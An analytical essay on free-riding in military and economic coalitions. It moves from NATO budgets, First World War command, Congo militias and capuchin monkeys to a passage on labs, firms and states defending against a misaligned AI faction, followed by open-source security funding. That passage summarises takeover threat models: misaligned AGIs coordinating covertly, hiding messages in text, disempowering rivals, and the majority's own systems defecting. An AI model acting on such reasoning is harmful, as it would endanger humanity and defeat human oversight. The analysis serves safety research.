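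Governments also have a reason to make their figures look good. In March 2026 NATO estimated that every member with armed forces had reached 2% of GDP in 2025. By July it had data on actual rather than planned spending, and ICDS found that Czechia (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%) had fallen short.

### Whether the total is too low

Comparing members' spending with each other cannot test the prediction that the alliance as a whole underinvests, because how evenly members share the costs does not show whether their total spending is enough.

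Nobody can observe what NATO would spend if a single decision-maker set its budget. The 3.5% target is the nearest thing to a joint decision, because the members agreed on it together and linked it to the forces that NATO plans to have. They will fall short of it by about 330 billion dollars in 2026, with European members and Canada accounting for about 240 billion and the United States for the rest. However, the members have until 2035 to meet the target, and because 32 governments negotiated it under American pressure, it could be higher or lower than a single decision-maker would choose.

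A single decision-maker would probably also get more military strength for the same money. European governments have cancelled the Future Combat Air System, a joint project to build a fighter aircraft, and ICDS considers the cancellation a setback for European capabilities. If each country then buys or develops its own aircraft, total spending may rise without a matching gain in strength.

The cost-sharing that Olson and Zeckhauser recommended remains marginal. NATO's common funds came to about 4.6 billion euros in 2025, less than 0.5% of what the members spent on defence. Each member pays a fixed percentage of these funds under a formula based on national income, and the United States pays about 15%. In 1960 it paid 37% of the cost of NATO's common facilities.

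### Threat, pledges and pressure

The cause of the increase in spending is difficult to identify because several things changed at once. Russia annexed Crimea in the same year that leaders made the 2% pledge. After the invasion of Ukraine, members made the 2% goal a minimum, and the United States demanded more from its allies.

American threats have also become more specific. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that US contributions to NATO would depend on whether other members met their targets. Olson and Zeckhauser had thought such a threat would be hard to believe. If allies believe it now, American pressure and the Russian threat reinforce each other, because a country that doubts American help has more reason to fear Russia.

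Differences between members help to separate these causes. Every member made the 2% pledge and faces American pressure, so neither can easily explain why Estonia spends more than twice as large a share of its GDP on defence as France does. The threat probably explains much of that gap.

For other members, the pledge or the pressure seems to matter more. ICDS counts ten that will spend only slightly more than 2% in 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Spain, Canada and Belgium were at 2% in 2025. Countries with such different economies and locations would be unlikely to reach the same figure if each considered only its own need for defence, so they seem to be spending the least that their allies will accept.

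In 2006, NATO set a guideline that members spend 2% of GDP on defence. Only three members were meeting it in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, which suggests that a target has little effect by itself.

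## Coalitions in actual fighting

Peacetime budgets cannot show whether allies keep free-riding once an enemy attacks them. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that in all-out war allies might stop cutting back their own effort when a partner does more. Their example was Britain, which kept up its effort while American forces grew between 1941 and 1944. But they gave the case only two sentences and no figures, relying on an official history of the British war economy and on Olson's book about wartime food supplies.

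Britain's steady effort has other possible explanations. American supplies helped Britain keep people in uniform and in arms factories. American troops made possible an invasion of France that Britain could not have attempted alone, so British soldiers became more useful as American numbers grew. Britain also had its own aims. Morey (2018) reports in *Successful Military Coalitions* that British leaders repeatedly argued for an invasion of the Balkans, which American leaders saw as a bid to control the region after the war. Britain might also have done more if it had counted the benefit to its allies, but nobody can observe how much it would have done.

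### Britain and France from 1914 to 1918

Britain held back early in the First World War. According to *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022), Lord Kitchener, the war minister, told Sir John French, who commanded the small British army in France, to keep losses to a minimum. Britain had few reinforcements and needed soldiers to defend its empire. Kitchener also told him never to come under an allied general's command, but Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, believed he had authority over every allied soldier on the front.

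In early September 1914, Joffre was planning a counter-attack along the river Marne. The Germans had just mauled the British at Mons, and Sir John French wanted to avoid exposed positions and remain free to retreat. Joffre went to Sir John's headquarters several times to plead for help, and the allies rearranged their units at the last minute. The dispute delayed the attack and gave the Germans more time to prepare their defences. Sir John followed Joffre's direction once the battle began, but took back full control when it was over.

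Kitchener's reasoning is close to the free-rider model. Britain alone bore the loss of a British soldier on the Marne, while France shared the benefit of the ground he helped to win. But part of the quarrel was about who should give the orders, and allies can disagree about that even when each is willing to take its share of the losses.

Britain and France kept their armies under separate command for most of the next three and a half years. Wolford describes their clashes over effort and casualties in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*. In March 1918 Germany launched a major offensive, hoping to win before the United States could bring its full strength to Europe. The British commander, Douglas Haig, needed to protect the Channel ports that supplied his army. Philippe Pétain, the French commander, had to cover Paris. Morey writes that each army acted to preserve itself instead of doing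 what would best stop the Germans, and that this almost proved fatal. The allies then gave the French general Ferdinand Foch responsibility for the whole coalition's strategy.

The emergency also ended a dispute with the Americans. Britain and France wanted to send each American division wherever the line most needed it as soon as it was trained. John Pershing, the American commander, had orders from Washington to keep the divisions together until they could fight in larger formations under American generals. American leaders feared that scattering the troops would harm morale and that others would get the credit for what they achieved. Waiting protected these interests, but British and French soldiers had to do the fighting in the meantime. During the German offensive, Pershing let his divisions go into the line after getting assurances that they would return to American command as soon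 as possible.

Under Foch, the allies stopped the offensive, attacked in August and obtained an armistice in November. Morey credits much of this success to the unified command but acknowledges that American reinforcements also mattered. Since both arrived within a few months of each other, it is impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed. The allies waited so long to unify their command because each government wanted to keep control of its own army. They gave up some control only when they might otherwise have been defeated.

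### What a single commander changes

Morey examined wars between states since 1816 to see whether unified command generally helps. He sorted coalitions into three types by how much control their members gave up. Under independent commands, the members agree on a plan and each carries out its own part. Under a joint command, two or more commanders direct the war together. Under a unified command, one officer can give orders to all the members' forces. He found that coalitions were more successful when their members gave up more control.

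The Arab states that fought Israel in 1948 had independent commands and planned to attack from several directions at once, so that Israel could not reinforce every front. The plan broke down before the fighting started, and the states then faced Israeli attacks separately. This is an unusually close parallel to a divided coalition facing a unified adversary, but Morey attributes the failure to poor coordination, which can ruin a coalition even if every member tries hard.

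A unified command also falls short of the united benchmark, in which one decision-maker sets the coalition's total effort. A commander like Foch decides how to use the troops that governments send, but the governments still decide how many to send and may restrict what those troops do. When NATO fought Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, national commanders sometimes refused orders from the American general Wesley Clark because their governments' rules did not allow the mission. Centralizing command can therefore improve coordination without reducing free-riding. Similarly, nine laboratories could put their security teams under one director and still assign too few engineers to those teams.

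Morey's comparison may overstate the value of unified command. Governments probably give up control more readily to allies whose aims they share, and such coalitions might win more often however command is organized. The comparison could also understate that value, because governments centralize command when they are close to losing. *How Friends Fight* adds that battlefield effectiveness may not be enough to hold a coalition together throughout a war.

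### Why win rates do not measure free-riding

Cappella Zielinski and Grauer collected data on 492 major battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Nearly a quarter of the sides in these battles were coalitions whose members fought together on the same battlefield. These coalitions won almost 54% of the time, compared with 45% for armies that fought alone.

Coalitions in which at least two members had recently fought a major battle together won nearly 60% of the time, compared with 40% for other coalitions. Having fought together before made no difference to coalitions that included American forces or consisted only of democracies, both of which usually won anyway. The overall difference may arise because partners learn to coordinate, as the British and French did after their difficulties on the Marne. But partners that fail badly in their first battle together may never fight a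 second, so experienced coalitions could be the ones that worked well from the start.

It is also unclear which states benefit from having partners. Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast (2018), in *Better Together Or Alone?*, argue that sharing a battlefield helps non-democracies but helps democracies much less. Democracies may therefore win often in coalitions for reasons other than having partners.

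Coalitions often form against strong opponents, because a state that can easily beat its enemy alone has little need of allies. Coalition win rates therefore reflect the strength of the opponents as well as the members' efforts, so the 54% figure does not show that free-riding does little harm in battle.

Suppose that a lone army faces an equally strong opponent and wins half the time under the lottery rule. Two other armies of the same strength join forces against an opponent one and a half times as strong as either of them, but each holds back a quarter of its strength. They also win half the time, although they would win 57% of the time at full strength. Comparing the two win rates would wrongly suggest that free-riding had not hurt the allies. Win rates can also mislead because states like to join a side that they expect to win, so a coalition might have an excellent record even though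 most of its members contributed little.

Free-riding may affect which wars take place. In *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) model a state that may challenge a great power and its partners. If the great power has more to gain from fighting, its partners free-ride more, but the coalition is better at deterring the challenger. Some of the coalitions with the most free-riding might therefore rarely appear in battle data. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* uses the escalation and outcomes of disputes to estimate a model in which a coalition's power depends on its members' effort as well as their resources.

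### Free-riding in the Second Congo War

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to find changes in an ally's fighting that are unrelated to the enemy's strength. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) used the weather to find such changes in the Second Congo War, which began in 1998 and drew foreign armies and many local militias into the Democratic Republic of Congo. Alliances in this war were loose. Rwanda and Uganda had supported a rebellion together, but in 1999 and 2000 they fought each other around Kisangani, and over 600 civilians died.

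The study covers 80 armed groups from 1998 to 2010 and measures each group's effort by the number of clashes it took part in each year. König and colleagues took some of the alliances and enmities from expert accounts, but inferred most from how the groups behaved in battle. In those cases, they counted two groups as allies if they had fought on the same side at least once and against each other no more than once. They counted two groups as enemies if they had fought each other at least twice and never on the same side. On average, a group had 2.4 allies and about three enemies.

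In their model, the groups compete for shares of territory and natural resources, and a group's strength is

own fighting + β × allies' fighting − γ × enemies' fighting

where β and γ are between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each group fights until its strength reaches a level that depends on the network of alliances and enmities, but not on how hard its allies happen to fight that year. If its allies have 100 more clashes, it can reach the same level with 100β fewer of its own. So β measures how far a group lets its allies' fighting replace its own. An enemy's clashes have the reverse effect, because the group has to fight more to keep up.

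Comparing how often a group and its allies fight would be misleading, because shared causes can hide free-riding. Allies often operate near one another, and a failed ceasefire could lead all of them to fight more. König and colleagues therefore looked at rainfall in the areas where a group's allies and enemies operated. Good rain makes farm work more rewarding, so militias find it harder to recruit, and mud makes it harder for them to move. When rain falls where a group's allies operate, they fight less for reasons that have little to do with the group itself.

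The method controls for rain in the group's own area. It would still fail if rain elsewhere affected the group in some other way, perhaps through food prices or migration. König and colleagues consider this unlikely, because Congo's regions traded little with each other and people moved mostly to escape violence.

The table shows how a group's own clashes change when other groups have 100 more in a year.

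| Who has 100 more clashes | Simple comparison | Estimate using rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| The group's allies | No clear change | 11 fewer |
| The group's enemies | 7 more | 8 more |
| Neutral groups | Not included | No clear change |

The estimate for allies is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 fewer clashes. The result for neutral groups is reassuring, since a flaw in the method might well have produced an effect there too. König and colleagues got similar results when they counted only battles and not smaller incidents.

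Each extra clash by an ally therefore reduces a group's own clashes by about a ninth of a clash, much less than the 90 cents per dollar in the two-nation example. But several allies can cut back at once. If a group with the average number of allies has 100 more clashes, its allies together have about 27 fewer, before anyone reacts further.

Coalition members that free-ride when an ally is strong fight more when it gets weaker, which helps the coalition. König and colleagues found that arms embargoes against particular groups would generally do little to reduce the violence, since other groups would make up for most of the lost fighting. A coalition whose members free-ride can therefore be harder to weaken than it looks.

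A group may take part in fewer clashes because its allies have driven away a common enemy, not because it is trying less hard. The number of clashes is also a poor guide to how many soldiers took part. Congo's groups had many enemies instead of one, so the estimate shows how allies respond to each other but not whether a divided coalition would beat a unified opponent.

### Monkeys that desert larger groups

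Crofoot and Gilby (2012), in *Cheating monkeys undermine group strength in enemy territory*, describe a field experiment in which they chose the opponents for groups of wild capuchin monkeys in Panama. Capuchin groups defend their ranges against neighbours, and small groups often hold their ground even when greatly outnumbered.

Larger groups have an advantage in real contests. Crofoot, Gilby and colleagues (2008), in *Interaction location outweighs the competitive advantage of numerical superiority in Cebus capucinus*, measured this advantage among six groups of capuchin monkeys. Yong (2011), in *Larger monkey groups lose fights because they contain more deserters*, reports that each extra member raised a group's odds of winning by 10%, while each 100 metres the group was from the centre of its range lowered them by 31%. By these figures, a group needs about four extra members to make up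 for each 100 metres.

Contests like these cannot show why small groups do so well. Small groups may care more about the land, or members of the larger group may leave the fighting to one another. To find out, Crofoot and Gilby simulated intrusions. According to the primatologist Brown, researchers using this method record a neighbouring group's calls and play them from a speaker about 80 metres from the edge of the group they are studying. Crofoot and Gilby varied the location and the size of the simulated group, then observed whether individual monkeys ran away or rushed towards the speaker.

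Monkeys were more likely to flee when their own group was larger than the intruding one. Each one-monkey increase in the group's size relative to the intruders raised the odds of flight by 25%. Location had an even larger effect. At the centre of the group's range, a monkey's odds of fleeing were 91% lower than at the edge, and its odds of rushing towards the loudspeaker were more than six times higher.

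Suppose 14 monkeys intrude on the centre of a range that belongs to a group of ten. Assume that the intruders behave as they would at the edge of their own range, and that a monkey there has an even chance of fleeing from a group of equal size. Because the intruders outnumber the residents by four, each intruder would flee 71% of the time, so only about four of the 14 would stay. Each resident would flee less than 4% of the time, so nearly all ten would stay, and the smaller group would have more members in the fight.

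The experiment measures only the monkeys' first reactions, because a loudspeaker cannot fight back. Monkeys also lack the pay, treaties and military courts that people use to keep soldiers in a fight, so the effect could be much smaller in human coalitions. Still, the difference between home and away resembles the result of De Dreu and colleagues' experiment, in which people gave more to defend what they had than to attack others.

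A large capuchin group that moves into a neighbour's range loses much of its advantage, because more of its members desert the farther it gets from home. Crofoot and Gilby think this may explain how groups of very different sizes can live side by side.

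## Laboratories, firms and states facing a misaligned AI faction

No coalition has yet had to fight a misaligned AI faction, and writers on AI safety disagree about how such a fight would go. But some laboratories, firms and states have begun to pay for shared defences, mostly against human attackers who use AI. Their conduct gives some idea of whether they would pay enough to defend against a worse opponent.

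### Why a well-behaved majority might fail

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop badly behaved ones. Attacking may be much easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Defenders may also have to prevent bad AGIs from existing, because fighting them later would not work. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

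Only part of this argument concerns free-riding. If an attacker needs one engineered virus and the defenders need a vaccine for eight billion people, a single commander would find the defence almost as hard as nine separate allies would. Distrust of AGIs would hold back a single government too. But a lack of resources can result from free-riding, as when a laboratory chooses to keep its chips for its own products and hopes that a competitor will search for rogue systems.

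Byrnes thinks only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or letting friendly AGIs defend the world without humans being able to correct them. One actor could take such a step for everyone's benefit, but would bear most of the blame if it went wrong. Byrnes expects responsible actors to be reluctant. Some might be waiting for somebody else to act, while others might think the measures are wrong.

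The allies may also be dangerous to one another. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd supposes that many people each own an AGI that obeys them. Any owner could hide an AGI, let it improve itself and then attack, and the first to attack would probably win. Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no second round. A majority in this position could fail even if every member contributed its full share to the common defence. In a later note, Herd adds that the first groups to control AGI will probably see the danger and try to stop others from getting it.

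Allies that are willing to contribute may still fail to agree on a plan. Suppose two states would each rather run a joint search for rogue systems than search separately, but each wants its own agency in charge. Once they settle on one agency, neither gains by backing out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that free-riding cannot arise in such games. But the states may never agree on an agency. Aligned and very intelligent AI systems could have the same trouble, because separately trained systems may differ over which offers are fair or which threats are bluffs. People differ in this way too. When researchers asked people to divide a sum of money with someone who could reject the offer, the average offer among Western university students was usually 42% to 48%, while the averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

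Delay can be as harmful as a lack of money. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AGI that wants to disempower every other powerful actor before it can defend itself. Let A be the time the first AGI needs to prepare its attack, L the time by which a second AGI lags behind it, and D the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

A < L + D

In one example, the attack takes about 30 days, the lag is about 15 and the defence takes about 3. Allowing for some uncertainty about each number, the attacker wins 0.3% of the time. If the defence takes 9 days because several allies each wait for another to begin, the attacker wins 8% of the time. If it takes 15 days, the attacker wins half the time.

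Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also discuss research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. A defender who looks for a single flaw will rarely find the same one as the attacker, but finding nearly all the flaws leaves the attacker little to exploit.

This makes a modest shortfall in defence dangerous. Suppose a system has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the defenders have a 99% chance of finding and repairing each flaw, there is an 83% chance that the attacker finds nothing it can use. That chance drops to 38% if the defenders' chance of repairing each flaw falls to 95%, and to 14% if it falls to 90%.

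### Why a divided majority might still win

If a misaligned faction would kill or disempower everyone, every member of the majority has a lot to lose. That makes each member fight harder, but it doesn't stop free-riding, as the example of the nine allies showed.

A company may also base its decisions on its shareholders' wealth, a much smaller stake than survival. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was valued at about 2 trillion dollars when its shares began trading in November 2026. A defensive measure that lowered the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth of a percentage point would protect about 2 billion dollars of that wealth. The world produces over 100 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so the same measure would be worth over 100 billion dollars to the world even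 if a takeover destroyed only one year's output. Managers also want to survive and might spend more than the share price justifies, but they answer to investors who can compare them with less cautious competitors.

A few technology firms own most of the world's AI computing power. This should help the majority, because those firms could supply most of a defence without waiting for the rest. In the constant-cost model, concentrated stakes matter more than concentrated ownership. Suppose the majority's combined stake is 900 and the faction's is 100. Nine allies with equal stakes win half the time, but if one ally holds half of the combined stake, the majority wins 82% of the time. A large state is the most plausible ally of this kind, because its government can weigh the losses of all its citizens and firms together.

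A majority can also waste much of its resources and still usually win. If it has 90 units against the faction's 10, as in the opening example, it wins 82% of the time when it uses half of them and 69% of the time when it uses a quarter.

These odds depend on the faction staying small. Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that AIs no more capable than people could outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give the AIs the advantage if they coordinated. Some of the majority's own systems might also be misaligned. If systems controlling half of the majority's 90 units joined the faction, the faction would have 55 units and the majority 45. If the majority then used only half of its remaining resources, it would win 29% of the time.

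Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be safer with many AGIs than with one, even if most were misaligned. If each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant AGI would probably be misaligned. In a large population, about a tenth would be aligned, and humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. The two acknowledge that long wars between AGIs could kill humans as bystanders. Their argument also depends on the misaligned AGIs not uniting.

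### Would the misaligned side be united?

Copies of one model might come close to being a single decision-maker, because they would probably share any goal about how the world should be arranged. But if each copy's goal is its own survival or reward, the copies can still be rivals for scarce resources such as data centres.

Misaligned AGIs from different developers would probably have different goals, and some people hope to turn them against each other. Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expects this to fail. Superintelligent systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating. They might inspect one another's code and agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their goals. They might also hide messages in ordinary text.

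Ruthenis finds these possibilities plausible but thinks a simpler argument is enough. Colonial powers that hated each other still cooperated to exploit the people whose land they took. They shared a history and met often, so they could bargain much more quickly with each other than with the local people. If a local leader offered to help one power against the other, the two powers would meet several times before the leader got an answer, and the rival could make a better offer. Humans dealing with superintelligent AIs would be in the local leader's position.

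The argument assumes that humans have no aligned AI as capable as the misaligned ones. If they do, their systems can join the negotiations and, if their owners let them, could use the same fast bargaining to divide the burden of the common defence. So the skills that would unite misaligned AGIs should also help to unite the majority. One reader replied to Ruthenis that partly aligned AIs would naturally gather around human interests. Misaligned ones might then form an opposing coalition out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War.

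The economist Robin Hanson treats an AI takeover as a revolution, in which the AIs would have to form a coalition. This should be hard for AIs that want different things. An AI that wants paper clips and one that wants coat hangers might both gain from defeating humans, but they would then have to divide the wire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's doubts about bargaining also apply to them, since they might have incompatible ideas of a fair division. Secrecy makes recruitment even harder, because an AI cannot easily tell a fellow conspirator from a human overseer posing as one.

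If coalitions are hard to form, both sides could free-ride and the majority could benefit, but that depends on what the misaligned systems do instead of forming a coalition. Suppose nine allies each have 100 at stake, effort has a constant cost, and control of the world is worth 100 to any misaligned system that gets all of it. New calculations with the lottery model give the following chances that the allies win.

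| The misaligned side | Allies deciding separately | Allies united |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 50% | 90% |
| Three systems that fight together and will split the prize equally | 75% | 96% |
| Three systems that fight together and will then fight over the prize | 90% | 99% |
| Three systems that each try to take control alone | 25% | 89% |

In the second and third cases, the misaligned systems free-ride on each other because each expects to keep only part of what they win, so the allies' chances improve a lot. In the last case, nobody on the misaligned side free-rides. The allies face three determined opponents instead of one, and they win only a quarter of the time if they are divided. Differing values among the misaligned systems would therefore protect the majority only if they made those systems fight less hard.

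The three systems have little reason to form a loose alliance, but some reason to become a unified adversary if they can trust a shared successor. Against divided allies, each system can expect a net gain of 6.25 whether it acts alone or joins the others in an attack and splits the prize equally. If they expect to fight over the prize, a joint attack is worth only 0.8 to each. If they instead hand everything to a shared successor, as Ruthenis imagines, each can expect 8.3.

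### What firms pay for shared defence

Outsiders cannot see what laboratories and states would spend against a misaligned faction, but they can see some of what firms spend on the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and copy for free. Banks, governments and AI laboratories all build on the same open-source components, so a flaw in one component exposes all of these users, and repairing it is a public good.

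In October 2026, two serious flaws in the programming language PHP led to emergency updates around the world. The flaws had existed for about ten years, and some European governments had to take websites offline while they dealt with them. PHP runs up to 70% of all websites, but the non-profit foundation that supports it has only one full-time employee (The Express Tribune, *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). Fourteen part-time contractors and an unpaid board do the rest of the work, and all the money comes from donations and grants (Открытые системы, *PHP Foundation*, 2026, in Russian).

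The foundation's Open Collective page, *PHP Foundation*, lists about 800 backers in a tier that starts at 5 dollars a month and about 70 in one that starts at 100. If all of them still paid the minimum, these two tiers would bring in about 11,000 dollars a month. Larger donors and grants add to this, but most firms that depend on PHP must be paying nothing, which makes this a clear case of free-riding.

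But more money might not have prevented the emergency. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation had found one of the two flaws in 2024 but stalled for months because PHP's developers could not agree on a fix. That is closer to the coordination failure that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes. The existing donations also helped. The PHP Architect podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* credits the foundation's funding with having PHP ready when the emergency came.

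The registries where programmers download open-source components are in a similar position. *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, describes teams of two or three people who run services with trillions of downloads a year. A handful of sponsors donate most of the computing. Downloads grow by 30% to 50% a year while funding stays flat, so at 40% growth, funding per download halves in about two years. The companies on OpenSSF's board acknowledge that this cannot continue and say they intend to pay as customers.

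Firms have contributed more since the danger became obvious. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts at least five new defence projects announced within two months, after AI laboratories gave selected partners models that were much better at finding flaws. Some of this spending mainly benefits the firm that pays. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a project that concentrates on the software Red Hat's own customers use, though it may help others too.

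Another of the five is Akrites, a shared team that repairs flaws in important open-source software. About 20 companies and organizations signed its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, in June 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed despite competing fiercely to develop AI. The signatories promised engineers, expertise and money without naming amounts, and admitted that "collectively, we need to contribute more." Each may supply its own engineers or pay for others, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a member is doing its share.

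### Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, sorted the ledger's entries as of 2 November.

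| Status of the findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed: withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed: not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Listed: reported to maintainers, with no recorded repair | 4,866 |
| Listed: repaired | 217 |

The gap between findings and repairs is growing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November but recorded only 15 more repairs.

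The ledger makes the record look worse than it is. *Glasswing*, a German article (Cornelißen, 2026), points out that the ledger covers only open-source software. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find flaws in their own products and repair them without announcing it. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as repaired. Some of the duplicates are probably flaws that others had already found and repaired. Even so, several thousand reported flaws have no recorded repair.

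The immediate cause is a shortage of capacity to check and repair flaws. By October, Anthropic's staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand, and the company said it did not have enough people to check the rest. Banks with access to the new models have told Chainguard, a security company, that they find flaws they are not equipped to repair. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* consider repair the real bottleneck.

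Free-riding probably helped cause the shortage. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many projects had no reliable funding even before AI coding tools gave their maintainers more work to review. A single decision-maker in charge of every firm that uses this software would also have a backlog today, because it could not train thousands of maintainers in a few months, but it would probably have hired more of them years ago. Firms were most tempted to free-ride during the years of preparation, as the theory predicts.

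Firms that search for software flaws can also leave volunteers to check their reports. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, received 45 reports and looked into 34. Of those, 19 described no real flaw, six described minor ones, and nine still awaited a decision.

Others have had too many people looking in the same place. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. Reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption, rose from about nine a month to about 70. These firms and researchers put too much effort into searching, which AI has made easy, and too little into repairs, but they were not holding effort back.

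Some of the new coalitions try to correct this. Athena, a group of two dozen companies led by Chainguard, removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. By late June, it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). One patch can address several findings, so Athena may have fixed more than a tenth of the flaws.

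Outsiders cannot always tell whether a firm is free-riding or short of staff. Researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews reports that fixes exist for the five flaws they made public but that many they reported privately remain open. The firms responsible may lack engineers, or they may be leaving the work to somebody else. Publicity may have hurried the five fixes, but security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so the fixes may have come first.

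### When the law or distrust prevents a deal

Allies may also hold back because they cannot legally agree to do more. Competition law in the United States and Europe generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce or sell. Laboratories that agreed to delay their next models until they had checked them for misalignment would therefore be on weaker legal ground, even if their reasons were good, than the members of Akrites, who can repair shared software without restricting anything.

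Suppose a laboratory that delays loses 10, but its delay is worth 3 to each of nine laboratories, including itself. A laboratory that delays alone has a net loss of 7. If all nine delay, each has a net gain of 17. The obvious solution to this free-riding problem is a contract that binds all nine, but competition law may block it.

No court can force a powerful state to keep a treaty. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe considers a deal in which two leading nations agree not to race to build AGI and to share the economic gains from it. Each would have to believe that the other will still keep its promise once AGI has made it richer and stronger. O'Keefe argues that AI systems that simply do what their owners want would have reasons to break the law for them, which makes such promises harder to believe. Systems that refused unlawful orders could help, but only if each nation could inspect the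 other's systems.

### Mandates, shared costs, leaders and promises

Governments can avoid the conflict with competition law by ordering every laboratory to delay, since a firm that obeys a rule has made no agreement with its rivals. Mandates also suit defences in which one careless member endangers the rest. Requiring firms to install repairs by a deadline, or to pay for the upkeep of the open-source code in their products, would be more useful than making them search harder for flaws, which would add to the pile of unread reports. The signatories of the Akrites letter likewise measure success by how many systems install a patch, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch. A misaligned faction could, however, escape national rules by moving to a country without them.

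Costs are easiest to share when a service can measure how much each company uses it. A registry could charge large companies by the download, but this would only roughly match what each gains, because the heaviest users don't necessarily have the most to lose. OpenSSF also describes benefits that a registry could reserve for paying customers, such as faster access and dedicated support. The registry should still give repairs to everyone, because an attacker who breaks into a company that didn't pay may reach those that did.

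A lead state or laboratory can act without waiting for an agreement. In July 2026 the United States launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and speed up repairs. The White House said the programme would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests better coordination but not much new money. Anthropic has led the search for flaws and has a private incentive to do so, because the work advertises its models. Neither the government nor Anthropic can install repairs on other people's computers without their consent.

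Leaders may also have to give up some control to keep their followers. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, started an alliance to develop open tools for AI security. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, notes that it is awkward for one company to largely direct an industry consortium. By September the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects.

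**Conditional commitments** protect each ally from contributing alone. In the nine-laboratory example, those that delay benefit if at least four do so, so a pledge that takes effect once four have signed is safe to sign. But each of the four would gain only 2, while each of the five that stayed out would gain 12 without delaying. A pledge that takes effect only if all nine sign removes this temptation, because a laboratory that refuses gives up its own gain of 17. However, it also allows any laboratory to block the deal or demand something in return for signing. Competition law could still forbid a pledge to delay, although a similar pledge to pay for software repairs should cause less difficulty.

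The best time to negotiate such terms may be before anyone knows who will be ahead. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects today's developers to find agreement easier than far-sighted AI systems would later, because the developers cannot yet tell which arrangement would favour them. A laboratory that is sure it will lead in a year has more reason to hold out for terms that favour it.
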